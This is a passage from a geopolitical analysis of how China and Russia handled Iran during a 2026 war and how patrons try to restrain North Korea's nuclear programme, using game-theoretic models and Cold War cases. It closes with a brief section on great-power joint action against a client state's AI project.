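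On the evening of 7 April, about an hour before Trump's deadline, Iran accepted a Pakistani proposal for a two-week truce. The New York Times, citing three Iranian officials, reported that China had made a last-minute push to persuade Tehran (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026). A senior Pakistani official also said, in The Standard's *In Pakistan's mediation to end Mideast war, China may hold the key*, that hopes were fading that night until China "stepped in and convinced Iran". Pakistan's prime minister publicly thanked five countries for their help and listed China first.

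These accounts probably overstate China's part somewhat. Pakistan depends heavily on Beijing and had reason to flatter it, and Iranian officials may have found it easier to say they were obliging a friend than yielding to a threat against their power stations. Still, Iranians and Pakistanis independently described the same intervention, and nobody seems to have disputed it.

China reportedly pressed Iran to accept a truce, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing wanted a long war to wear down the United States. Semafor's *China reportedly pressed Iran to accept truce* (2026) attributed China's diplomacy to a need to avert a global crisis, and noted that some analysts had expected China to welcome a long war when the fighting began.

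The ceasefire helped both China's oil supply and the Iranian government, so it does not show which of the two China was acting for. Tehran escaped a threatened attack on its power plants and bridges, and Al-Monitor judged the terms favourable to it. China's later conduct is better evidence of its motive. In September, Reuters reported that Beijing was pressing Iran to restrain the Houthis, whose offensive threatened another route for China's energy supplies. Iran replied that peace in the region depended on ending the war against it. If China had been concerned only with Iran's government, it would have had less reason to object to the offensive, which gave Iran leverage.

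### Reports of Russian help

On 6 March CNN and The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russia was telling Iran where to find American warships and aircraft. The Associated Press later reported, citing American and European officials, that Russia was also delivering drones, including improved versions of a design Iran had earlier supplied to Russia. In June, Bloomberg News reported a Western intelligence assessment that Russian deliveries during the ceasefire had helped restore Iran's missile stocks to about three-quarters of their pre-war level. In October the Associated Press found that Russian satellite passes matched the timing of several attacks by Iran's allies, including drone strikes on a Saudi oil pipeline.

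Some of the evidence comes from Russian documents that Dallas Analytics, a private Ukrainian intelligence firm, obtained in November. They concern an arrangement to supply Iran with 90 launchers for helicopter-fired missiles. According to i24NEWS's *Russian experts helping Iran develop ICBM engine* (2026), the documents do not show whether Russia delivered the launchers.

The Kremlin has refused to discuss the reports rather than deny them. Asked on 23 July about Russian help with strikes on American sites, its spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that reports of "some suspicions" were no reason to comment, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Trump has also played the matter down, writing in October that Russia was doing "very little, if anything" for Iran. His military was more concerned, and in November its Middle East command set up a task force to stop advanced weapons from reaching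 Iran overland and across the Caspian Sea, which has Russia on its northern shore.

Most of these claims come from anonymous officials in governments hostile to Russia or Iran, and outsiders cannot check the quantities. But Russia very likely gave Iran some military help, because there are many such claims from several countries, and the American president had a political interest in rejecting them.

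The largest reported deliveries came during the ceasefire, after the greatest danger to the government had passed. A patron trying to save the government would have sent missiles in March, although moving them under heavy bombardment would have been difficult. The timing fits somewhat better with a wish to keep Iran able to fight. Gabuev and Umarov suggest another motive for the targeting data, if the reports are true: Russia may have been retaliating in kind for American intelligence that has helped Ukraine kill thousands of Russian soldiers.

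### Reports of Chinese help

Reports about China mostly concern companies, and it is often unclear how much the government knew or approved.

Some of the help predates the war. In April the Financial Times reported, from leaked Iranian military documents, that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had secretly acquired a Chinese reconnaissance satellite in late 2024 and used it to watch military sites. China's foreign ministry denied this. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese satellite companies, accusing them of giving Iran imagery. A US congressional commission said that Iran had guided attacks with BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, but this is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions because anyone with a receiver can use BeiDou's civilian signal.

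CNN reported on 11 April that China was preparing to ship shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missiles to Iran through third countries. The foreign ministry denied this too, and Trump said Xi had assured him in a letter that China was not supplying weapons. In May NBC News reported that a Chinese-made missile of this type had probably shot down an American F-15E fighter in April. Reuters reported in July that Iran had bought 300 to 400 such missiles from China. Iran may have bought some before the war, so the reports do not prove that Xi's assurance was false.

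In the most serious account, The Wall Street Journal reported in September that imagery from China had helped Iran carry out an attack on an air base in Jordan that killed three Americans on 17 June. It also reported that China had provided about 1,300 shipments of drone and missile parts in the first half of the year, or about seven a day. Many such parts have civilian uses, and Beijing might miss an individual shipment. But it probably would have noticed a flow of that size, so at the very least it did not try hard to stop the shipments.

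### A shared statement and a rocket engine

In September 2026 Xi travelled to the United States, where he and Trump agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. That month China and Russia vetoed the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel.

China can oppose an Iranian bomb and also oppose a panel that might have named Chinese companies, because the veto did not affect the IAEA's role in inspecting nuclear sites. But the statement required very little of anyone. Iran has already promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, and Xi did not publicly threaten any penalty if Iran broke that promise or kept inspectors out. If China had put nonproliferation first, it would have wanted more scrutiny of Iran in a year when nobody could account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent.

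Xi and Trump also agreed that nobody should charge tolls on international waterways. This offered Chinese shipping a concrete benefit and contradicted Iran's claim to control the strait. On that point, Beijing openly sided with Washington against its client during the war.

Russia's conduct is harder to reconcile with nonproliferation. On 2 December The Wall Street Journal, citing Western officials, reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran with the RD-250, a Soviet-designed rocket engine that powers some of Russia's nuclear-capable intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to i24NEWS, Iran received information about the engine from North Korea in 2011 but struggled to copy it. The Russian company that designed the engine then gave technical support, and other Russian firms supplied materials and parts. Iran first tested the engine in March 2025, almost a year before the war,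 so the cooperation did not begin as a response to the American attack.

Russian experts are also working on Iranian space rockets, which Western officials regard as a cover for missile development. Some American officials think that Russia is deliberately moving slowly and that Iran could be years from a working missile. A slow pace would let Russia keep Iran's gratitude while delaying Iran's ability to strike any European city, including Moscow.

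An intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead does little damage for its cost, so such missiles make most sense for a state that has nuclear warheads or expects to get them. If the report is right, nonproliferation was not Russia's first concern in Iran before or during the war. Moscow might still see no conflict between helping Iran with long-range missiles and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons, since Russia had offered in March to remove Iran's enriched uranium.

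### Does China care who governs Iran?

Sun says that Beijing does not care who governs Iran as long as the oil flows. She calls it "regime agnostic" and thinks it might even welcome an Iran that gave up its military ambitions and concentrated on its economy. In her account, Chinese analysts have lost faith in the Islamic Republic since 2023. They saw Iran do little to help Hamas and Hezbollah as Israel devastated both, and they thought its retaliation for attacks on itself was feeble. They also took the success of Israeli spies as a sign that Iranian officials did not believe in their own state.

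Chatham House thought instead that Beijing feared a successor government aligned with the West. It also thought a weakened Iran would depend more on China, which gives Beijing a reason to prefer a weakened Islamic Republic to a new government with other partners. But Chatham House did not expect China to give up much for that preference. Xi and Trump had discussed Iran, Taiwan and trade in a phone call on 4 February, and Chatham House suggested that Beijing might soften its language on Iran in return for concessions on issues of more direct concern to China.

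Sun and Chatham House disagree about how China would feel if Iran's government fell. The war cannot settle the argument, because the government has not fallen and both views predict roughly the caution that Beijing showed in March. The events of that month suggest that any loss China would suffer from a pro-Western Iran was not enough to justify an open quarrel with Trump. Brookings' *Beijing's playbook for the US-Iran war* (2026) came to a similar view in May, describing Iran as a "mid-tier partner" and Beijing as neither enthused nor anguished about the war.

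Sun also predicted that if Iran fought back and survived, China would find it hard to keep refusing help, because refusing would expose its lack of commitment to a partner that had proved itself. China would then support Iran as it had supported Russia over Ukraine, by supplying parts and technology and buying oil. This prediction has held up fairly well. The reports of Chinese parts and imagery fit it, although some of the trade began before the war and may have just continued. If she is right about the reason, China was protecting its reputation as a partner and became more willing to help as the government looked less likely to fall, whereas a patron trying to prevent a collapse would become more willing to help as the government looked more likely to fall.

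She was less accurate about energy. She expected that a long closure of the strait could push China into a stronger response, because its oil reserves could cover only a short disruption. China got through the summer on its stocks and its large supply of coal and renewable power. Energy concerns seem to have given Beijing a reason to press for a ceasefire, but not an urgent one.

Other writers stress how much China gained. *How the War on Iran Benefits China's Economic and Energy Goals* (Yan, 2026) disputes that the war would hurt China by cutting off its oil. By early summer, many analysts counted China among the war's main winners, since the United States had moved forces out of the Pacific and used up weapons that would take years to replace. *What the Iran War Means for China* (Liu, 2026) agrees that a less credible Washington is in one sense good for Beijing, but argues that China fears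 American volatility more than American power. *Beijing's approach to the conflict in Iran and its implications for China*, a set of expert comments from Brookings, weighs the diplomatic opportunities against economic instability and finds that Beijing had little influence over how the war unfolded.

China's ceasefire diplomacy suggests that Beijing profited from the war without having wanted it. Brookings' *Beyond winning and losing* supports this view, saying that Beijing does not see the war mainly as a contest for influence. The 1,300 shipments are the best evidence against this view, because they helped Iran keep fighting Americans. But Chinese companies sold drone parts to many customers before the war, and profit alone could explain much of the trade.

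Energy is therefore the motive that best fits China's record on Iran, followed by a wish to deny the United States international approval for using force. China may still prefer Iran's present government to a pro-Western one, but it did not put that preference first. It probably opposes an Iranian bomb, though in 2026 it did little about it beyond issuing a statement.

### What Russia gained from the war

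Russia sells oil, so the closure of the strait made it richer. Reuters calculated in April that Russia's main oil tax would bring in about 700 billion roubles ($9 billion) that month, up from 327 billion in March. Washington had so few ways to calm the market that on 6 March it gave India a 30-day waiver to buy Russian oil already at sea. The war also used American air defence missiles that Ukraine needed.

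All this gave Moscow, but not Beijing, reasons to want the war to continue. Russia's reported help to Iran fits that motive well, since targeting data and missiles make the war more expensive for the United States without committing Russian troops. There is no comparable account of Russia persuading Iran to stop fighting, although it publicly welcomed the June memorandum and warned against further attacks in November.

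The same help also made the Iranian government safer, and Moscow would lose a useful partner if that government fell. Russia might have sent only satellite data and missiles because, with so much of its army in Ukraine, it could spare nothing else. The war therefore does not show how much Russia values the government for its own sake. Moscow was, however, willing to give more military help than Beijing was, despite having far less to spare, and to let that help be used in attacks on American forces while it negotiated with Washington over Ukraine.

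The war has hardly tested Russia's fear of a pro-American Iran. The Islamic Republic is still in power and still fighting the United States, so Moscow has not had to choose between a nuclear-armed Iran and one reconciled with Washington.

### Why North Korea would be a different test

None of this shows that China would stand aside if the United States attacked North Korea. In January, after protests and a violent crackdown in Iran, RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, observed that China did not appear to be a significant factor there and explained why North Korea matters more to Beijing.

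North Korea has defence treaties with China, signed in 1961, and Russia, signed in 2024, that promise military help in case of attack. The partnership treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 contains no such promise and only forbids each side to assist an aggressor against the other. A defence treaty does not guarantee help, and Mastro's interviews gave little sign that China felt bound by its own. But North Korean soldiers have already fought for Russia, helping it drive Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region in 2024 and 2025. Russia owes Kim more than it owes Iran, and its fear of losing him as a supplier of shells and soldiers would probably last as long as the war in Ukraine does.

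The border matters more for China. American troops in North Korea could reach the Yalu, whereas American aircraft over Tehran do not threaten Chinese territory. Iran is not a territorial buffer like the one China went to war over in 1950. In the inequality, C is therefore higher in Korea. So is d, because Chinese troops could cross the border within hours and decide who controlled much of the country. The cost of intervening, K, would also be higher, since China would risk fighting one nuclear power beside another that was collapsing.

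North Korea's finished arsenal makes such a test less likely there. The United States attacked Iran, which had no bomb, twice within nine months, and did not attack North Korea, which has dozens. Kim has almost certainly noticed the difference. If the war has made him even less willing to disarm, then p, the chance that sanctions would disarm him, has fallen since February. China would then have a stronger reason to refuse sanctions, even if it values his government no more than before.

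## Why patrons struggle to restrain clients, and when they have succeeded

North Korea gets most of its oil from China and has tested six nuclear weapons over China's objections. Beijing could do enormous damage to Kim Jong Un's government by closing its oil pipeline to North Korea, but threatening to do so will change Kim's behaviour only if he thinks Beijing might go through with it.

### Why a lifeline makes a poor threat

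A client's greater dependence can weaken its patron's threat to cut off supplies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client values its weapons at 10 points and its patron's supplies at 15. If it sees a 70 percent chance of a cut-off, it expects to lose 10.5 points by keeping the weapons, so it gives them up. Now suppose the client relies on the patron so heavily that it would lose 40 points in a cut-off and its government might fall. The patron fears a collapse, so the client puts the chance of a cut-off at only 10 percent. It expects to lose 4 points by keeping the weapons, so it keeps them.

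Kim can judge as easily as Xi Jinping can whether the pressure condition favours a cut-off. If he thinks it doesn't, he can refuse China's requests and expect the oil to keep coming. Hotta (2016), in *China's Aid to North Korea*, describes Pyongyang as acting independently up to the point where Beijing might abandon it. According to a South Korean newspaper account that Hotta cites, China's leaders met in August 2009, three months after the North's second nuclear test, and discussed cutting aid and giving up the 1961 defence treaty. They kept both, and decided to handle the nuclear issue separately from the rest of the relationship. If the account is right, they chose not to use their leverage.

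A patron that carries out its threat may have nothing left to withhold. In 2008 Zha Daojiong, an energy expert at Peking University, reminded an American diplomat that the Soviet Union had stopped selling oil to China in 1961 to change its behaviour. China responded by becoming self-sufficient, according to US Embassy Beijing's *Chinese Academic Discusses PRC Oil Exports to North Korea* (2008). The diplomat noted that China had oil fields to develop, whereas North Korea has no comparable fields. But Soviet pressure on China's nuclear programme also failed. Moscow withdrew its promise of a sample bomb in 1959 and its technical advisers in 1960. China tested its own bomb in 1964, by which time the two countries were rivals.

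North Korea has already survived a large loss of oil and a famine while continuing its nuclear work. In the 1980s it imported about 2 million tons of oil a year from China and the Soviet Union, but by the early 2010s it imported only about a quarter as much, by Hotta's figures. Part of the fall came after the Soviet Union opened relations with South Korea in 1990 and stopped subsidising the North. Moscow then had little influence in Pyongyang for most of the next decade.

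### The oil stoppage of 2003

A patron might make its threats more believable by briefly cutting supplies as a warning. The best-known example is a three-day halt in Chinese oil deliveries in early 2003, soon after North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scholars have repeated the story, but it rests on press reports, as an account from the Hoover Institution acknowledges.

The fullest of those reports, Dawn's *China 'snubs' North Korea* (2003), relies on unnamed diplomatic sources, who said the oil stopped after Wang Yi, then a deputy foreign minister, warned his North Korean visitor that China might drop its opposition to sanctions. China officially blamed a technical problem. The Mail & Guardian's *China cuts oil supply to North Korea* (2003) puts the halt in early March, after a missile test, but a Japanese newspaper quoted in Derbyshire's *Will China Help With Nk?* put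 it in February and wrote of "heavy oil".

Chinese sources did not confirm the story. The state oil company denied any halt in the previous two months. Zhang Liangui, a policy adviser at the Central Party School who favoured a tougher line on Pyongyang, could not confirm that China had cut off the oil to send a message, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Watching Iraq, China begins to lean on North Korea*. Five years later Zha told the American diplomat that China had stopped the oil three times, but he named only 1979 and 2006. When asked about the third, he said there had been only two.

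The pipeline's operating limits are another reason to doubt the three-day halt. Crude oil from China's Daqing field is waxy and sets at 24 degrees Celsius. Hotta found the operator's rules from 2001, which allow a stoppage of no more than two hours in February or March and twelve in summer. A leak in April 1995 stopped the flow for 55 hours and almost clogged the pipe. A three-day halt in winter would have lasted 36 times as long as the rules allow. The operator may have taken that risk, or China may have held back some other fuel that travelled by rail or ship, which would fit the mention of heavy oil.

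Deliveries to North Korea were probably interrupted, since several newspapers heard about it from diplomats, although they may all have spoken to the same few people. Beijing may have meant the interruption as a warning, or it may have been punishing North Korea for unpaid bills, as the Mail & Guardian suggested. North Korea did come to talks in Beijing that April, but the United States had just invaded Iraq, which gave Pyongyang a separate reason to negotiate.

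In April 2005 an American envoy asked China for a "technical" interruption of fuel. A Chinese official, Yang Xiyu, replied that it would seriously damage the pipeline, according to China Daily's *China rejects request to cut off N. Korea oil* (2005). This was true, but it was also an excuse. Hotta puts the minimum safe flow at about 525,000 tons a year, exactly the cap that the Security Council later set on crude oil, but also points out that China could close the pipeline and send any quantity of oil by sea. The risk of wax damaging the pipeline is therefore a poor reason never to reduce the oil supply, even if it is a good reason not to stop the flow for three days.

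The two real stoppages had opposite results, according to Zha. In 1979, after the assassination of South Korea's president, North Korean troops began moving south. China announced pipeline trouble that might take two months to repair, and the troops turned back. In September 2006, China stopped the oil for three days after a round of missile tests, but the North only became "tougher" and tested its first nuclear weapon the next month. Zha said he was no specialist on North Korea, and his account of 1979 comes from a single conversation, so it needs better evidence. Still, it makes sense that a short stoppage could reverse a troop movement, which is easy to undo, but fail to restrain a nuclear programme.

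### When a client has two patrons

A threat to cut supplies is weaker still if another country will replace them. Suppose China and Russia each choose whether to squeeze North Korea or supply it. The table lists China's payoff first.

| | Russia squeezes | Russia supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **China squeezes** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **China supplies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both patrons squeeze the North, they have a fair chance of limiting its weapons and neither loses influence to the other, so each gets 3. If only one squeezes, the North turns to the other for help. The patron that supplies it gains a grateful client and gets 4, while the one that squeezes loses its influence without disarming the North and gets 0. If both supply the North, it keeps its weapons and the patrons share the influence, so each gets 1.

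If China expects Russia to squeeze the client, it gets 4 by supplying and 3 by squeezing. If it expects Russia to supply, it gets 1 by supplying and 0 by squeezing. China therefore does better by supplying in either case, and so does Russia. In this prisoner's dilemma, both supply and get 1, although each would get 3 if both squeezed.

Repeated dealings can change the result. Suppose the patrons face the same choice every year, and each will squeeze for as long as the other does but will supply forever once the other cheats. Cheating then brings one extra point this year (4 instead of 3) and costs two points in every later year (1 instead of 3). Let *w* be the weight a patron gives to next year compared with this one. Squeezing pays if

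2w / (1 − w) ≥ 1,

which means that w must be at least one third. Most governments are probably that patient, if they expect the relationship to last.

The calculation assumes that each patron notices at once when the other cheats. If detection takes two years, the cheat collects the extra point twice and w must be at least 0.58; if it takes four years, w must be at least 0.76. Independent monitoring therefore helps rivals cooperate even when the monitors cannot punish anyone, and the end of the North Korea panel in 2024 made joint pressure harder to sustain. China and Russia both put pressure on North Korea, though unevenly, while the panel was working and both were voting for sanctions. Repeated interaction makes joint pressure possible but does not guarantee it, because two patrons who expect each other to keep supplying the client will both keep doing so.

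Monitoring helps only if both patrons prefer joint pressure to both supplying the client. Russia now gets shells, missiles and soldiers from North Korea. If these raise Russia's payoff from supplying to 3.5 even when China also supplies, Russia prefers both supplying to joint pressure, and more patience or inspection would not change that preference.

### Russia's 2024 treaty and China's response

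Vladimir Putin and Kim signed their treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024. If an armed attack puts either country in a state of war, the other must provide military and other help without delay. The deal let Kim trade weapons and troops for oil, food and weapons technology, and gave him more leverage with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China reasserts itself to contain North Korea's tilt towards Russia* (2026).

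Two days later, Karishma Vaswani wrote in a Straits Times commentary, *Why it's harder for China to keep North Korea in line* (2026), that Kim was still the weaker partner but had far more room to resist Chinese pressure over his weapons. His arsenal had also grown, to about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, by a Swedish institute's estimate.

Since 2025 China has tried to win Kim back by supplying more, as the game predicts. The road bridge at Dandong finally opened in October 2026 (Bahk, 2026, *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen*). Xi went to Pyongyang for the June summit even though, as Jenny Town notes in *Xi Jinping's Visit to Pyongyang* (Town, Lee and colleagues, 2026), North Korea had signalled beforehand that its nuclear programme was off limits.

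This has earned China goodwill, but it is less clear whether it has given China more influence. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) doubted that closer ties would give Beijing more leverage. The day after Kim met Xi in December, a North Korean government delegation flew to Russia. Hong Min, a South Korean researcher quoted by Bahk, noted that Xi had asked the two countries to protect their "respective" strategic interests. He took this to mean that China would leave Kim free to deal with Moscow and would expect the same freedom in dealing with Washington.

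The game doesn't fit perfectly, because China and Russia supply different things. Yang Moo-jin, another South Korean scholar, summed up Kim's policy for Bahk as "Security with Russia, the economy with China." Russia could not easily replace the Chinese goods that make up nearly all of the North's recorded trade, so China would keep some influence even if it applied pressure alone. China may already be using a little of that influence. Choi Eun-ju, an analyst who visited the border in September, told the Associated Press that Kim was probably dissatisfied with how modestly trade had grown since June, according to ABC News.

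Competition with Russia also cannot explain how China's lenient policy began, because China's May 2022 veto came before Russia was known to be buying North Korean shells. And the competition may not last. Lim Soo-ho, of a South Korean think tank, told the Associated Press that Kim cannot know what Russia will want from him after the war in Ukraine, so he needs China as a safety net.

### How Washington and Moscow worked together

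During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union faced much the same dilemma with much larger stakes, yet they still cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) gives the fullest explanation. It compares the two superpowers to a cartel, in which rival firms agree to hold back because each gains if all do.

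In their account, both superpowers learned from early proliferation that a nuclear-armed ally is harder to lead. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first test, and China had become Moscow's rival. Each superpower therefore wanted to keep its own allies from building bombs. But if only one superpower pressed its allies, it might lose them or find that the other side's allies were arming. As Maddux and Macdonald (2017) explain in *Article Review Forum 68*, acting together let the superpowers share the burden of enforcement and avoid being exploited by each other. In the game above, this means each avoids the risk of getting 0 while its rival gets 4.

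Coercing every state would have been too much even for two superpowers. So they also offered a bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave other states access to civilian nuclear technology and some confidence that their neighbours would not arm either. Most states joined willingly, which left only a few to coerce. The alliances also helped, since a state could do without a bomb if it was certain that its superpower would protect it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out. Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it.

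Moscow used nuclear exports to bring its clients into the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Libya ratified it in 1975, when it wanted a Soviet research reactor. North Korea joined in December 1985 after Moscow promised it power reactors, which it never received. Membership did little to restrain the North, which admitted no regular inspectors until 1992. Cuba stayed out of the treaty until 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two superpowers also shared information. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test.

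Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the theory in the same forum, thinks it gives too little weight to the rest of the Cold War. He argues that the superpowers cooperated because each could by then destroy the other, and because Moscow was especially afraid of a West German bomb. He adds that when nonproliferation clashed with wider strategy, both governments put strategy first. If Nuti is right, collusion depended on a fear the superpowers shared in Europe, and China and Russia have no equivalent fear about North Korea today. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing great-power competition is now eroding the old system.

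### Threatening to abandon an ally

A patron's promise of protection is not enough to keep a client from seeking nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued them, including some that hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, explains that no client can be sure its patron will still protect it in twenty years. To stop a client from building a bomb, the patron has to threaten to leave it undefended if it continues and promise to keep defending it if it stops. The threat works best on a client that depends heavily on the patron's forces.

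Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany, which was interested in nuclear weapons from the 1950s despite the hundreds of thousands of American troops stationed there. Washington combined threats with assurances, and Bonn signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the case convincing but asks how much assurance is enough. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear fleet, Bonn began to consider a bomb again, although the troops remained. Miller also asks why clients start programmes that their patron will probably stop. His answer for West Germany is that Washington had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

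After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began secret work on a bomb. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and warned that the whole relationship, including the alliance, was at risk. Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976, and most of the remaining American troops stayed.

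The United States took longer to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons work. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but its scientists kept working towards a weapon. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan bought its weapons and much of its reactor fuel from the United States and had few other governments to turn to, but Washington still needed a spy to discover that Taiwan had broken its 1976 promise.

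Bell and colleagues (2023) add Sweden to the list of states that Washington coerced or persuaded. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases matter most here because both governments faced a dangerous neighbour, as Kim would say he does.

China cannot easily copy this method. According to Hotta, the retired Chinese admiral Yin Zhuo said in 2013 that China had no troops in North Korea and no command over its army. China therefore has no garrison to withdraw. It could renounce the 1961 treaty, but Kim now has nuclear weapons and a treaty with Russia to rely on. China can still withhold food, fuel and goods, but this would weaken Kim's hold on power more directly than the loss of a guarantee would. Washington could frighten Park with little risk that his government would quickly fall.

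### Israel and Pakistan

The United States has also let allies build nuclear weapons when it had higher priorities. John F. Kennedy pressed Israel hard for inspections of its reactor at Dimona in 1963. By the end of the decade Israel had the means to make a bomb, and in 1969 Richard Nixon reached a private understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir. Under it, Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one, and Washington would stop pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

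Pakistan's case is closer to what China and Russia do now. Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Hal Brands in the forum edited by Maddux). Ronald Reagan's administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years.

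From 1985, American law allowed aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so every year until 1990. Washington cut off the aid that October, after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. The change probably had more to do with the Soviet withdrawal than with new intelligence about Pakistan's nuclear program.

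Work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, discussed in the same forum, finds that Washington still pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to hide their nuclear weapons and not to test them. Pakistan did not test until 1998. Macdonald concludes that this research makes American policy look tougher than its reputation but does not overturn the view that Washington went easier on valuable allies. Russia has been less discreet about North Korea's weapons, with Lavrov publicly calling the issue closed. But Russia needs Kim's help in Ukraine much as the United States needed Pakistan's in Afghanistan. Great powers ordinarily put allies ahead of nonproliferation, so any explanation that depends on something peculiar to Beijing or Moscow has to account for how the United States treated Pakistan.

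### Does military reach explain who objects?

In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a nuclear weapon protects its owner from invasion, and so most limits the countries that could otherwise have invaded. He therefore expects a state to oppose proliferation most strongly where it can send its own army. Where it cannot, it has less to lose, and it may even help a country get the bomb if that would constrain a rival. His examples include China, which gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s and so made trouble for India.

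The theory explains why the United States, which can send forces almost anywhere, has usually objected the most to the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly states. It explains less well why Washington stopped South Korea from building them but subsidised Pakistan, since American forces could reach both countries.

Kroenig's theory predicts that China will oppose a bomb in neighbouring North Korea more strongly than one in distant Iran. China's record on sanctions fits this prediction, since it voted to ban most of North Korea's exports, whereas UN sanctions never stopped it from buying Iranian oil. Its diplomacy in 2026 suggests the opposite. Xi agreed with Donald Trump that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons, but did not mention North Korea's weapons in public at either summit with Kim. Kroenig could reply that North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so China's army has lost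 its freedom to intervene there, while Iran can still be prevented from building a bomb.

Russia is harder for his theory to explain. It has a short land border with North Korea and can reach Iran across the Caspian Sea, so its reach gives it little reason to accept one programme and object to the other. Its geography also did not change between 2010, when it withheld S-300 missiles from Iran, and its recent help to both countries. The theory can account for this shift because the war in Ukraine has left Russia with fewer soldiers to send elsewhere, but a simpler explanation is that the war made Russia need weapons and partners.

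Kroenig's theory addresses how much a patron values nonproliferation when it decides whether to pressure a client. It leaves out how much the patron needs the client for other purposes, which seems to have mattered more in Pakistan and North Korea.

### When a patron restrains its client

The successes and failures suggest that a patron has the best chance when most of the following hold.

1. **The patron can afford to carry out its threat.** Washington could have reduced its support for Seoul without expecting the government to collapse.
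2. **Nobody else will replace what it withholds.** Taiwan had few other suppliers, while North Korea has Russia.
3. **The client believes that it will be safe if it complies.** West Germany wavered when the American offer got worse.
4. **The patron finds out before the client has a finished weapon.** After that, as with Israel, it may be able to limit only testing and publicity.
5. **The patron does not need the client more urgently for something else.** Pakistan was safe from American sanctions for as long as the Soviet army was in Afghanistan.

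This list comes from a handful of mostly American cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on other cases. The conditions also affect one another. A patron that urgently needs a client cannot risk cutting it off, and a client that doubts its patron's protection will look for a second patron.

China meets few of these conditions in North Korea. It fears that a full cut-off might destabilize the country, Russia can replace some of China's supplies, and Kim has had nuclear weapons for years. Russia meets even fewer while it is fighting in Ukraine. If that war ended, Moscow would need Kim less and Beijing would have less reason to compete for him. But they would then be trying to get him to give up an existing arsenal, and neither superpower ever persuaded a client to do that during the Cold War.

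Iran looks easier to restrain than North Korea in two ways. It has no known weapon, and neither China nor Russia depends on it as Russia depends on North Korea. But they would find it hard to persuade Tehran that it would be safe without a bomb, after a year in which the United States and Israel bombed it and neither patron came to its defence.

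## What joint action against a client state's AI project would require

Some writers want rival great powers to take *joint action* against dangerous AI projects in other states, ranging from withholding chips to bombing a data centre. They worry mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. They think certain AI systems could harm every country, including the builder's patron, without anyone intending it, whereas a nuclear weapon harms people only if someone fires, loses or mishandles it.

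*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three dangers. Terrorists could misuse AI to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Developers could lose control of a system, especially if they let AI automate AI research and the system improved faster than anyone could check. One state could gain power suddenly, for example by using AI to locate a rival's nuclear submarines.

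A patron would fear some of these dangers more than others. If North Korea used AI to attack American power stations, China and Russia might suffer little. But an engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system could reach their own populations, and a client that gained a decisive weapon would no longer need a patron. The patron's gain from stopping the project, N in the pressure condition pN > qC, therefore depends on which danger it expects.

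### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded a data company. They expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one of them dominance. They would rely on keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from "rogue actors", by which they mostly mean terrorists.

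Some proponents of chip controls hope that if the United States treats advanced chips like bomb material, China will do the same. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent, through which Washington helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials after the Soviet Union broke up.

But that programme dealt with theft and loss, which neither government wanted. A patron that sends chips to its client has chosen the recipient, as China did when it gave Pakistan a bomb design. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against letting "rogue regimes" acquire large stocks of chips, but in their chapters on deterrence and nonproliferation they do not consider a regime that a great power protects. China might agree to keep chips from terrorists and still regard North Korea as a legitimate customer.

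### A draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

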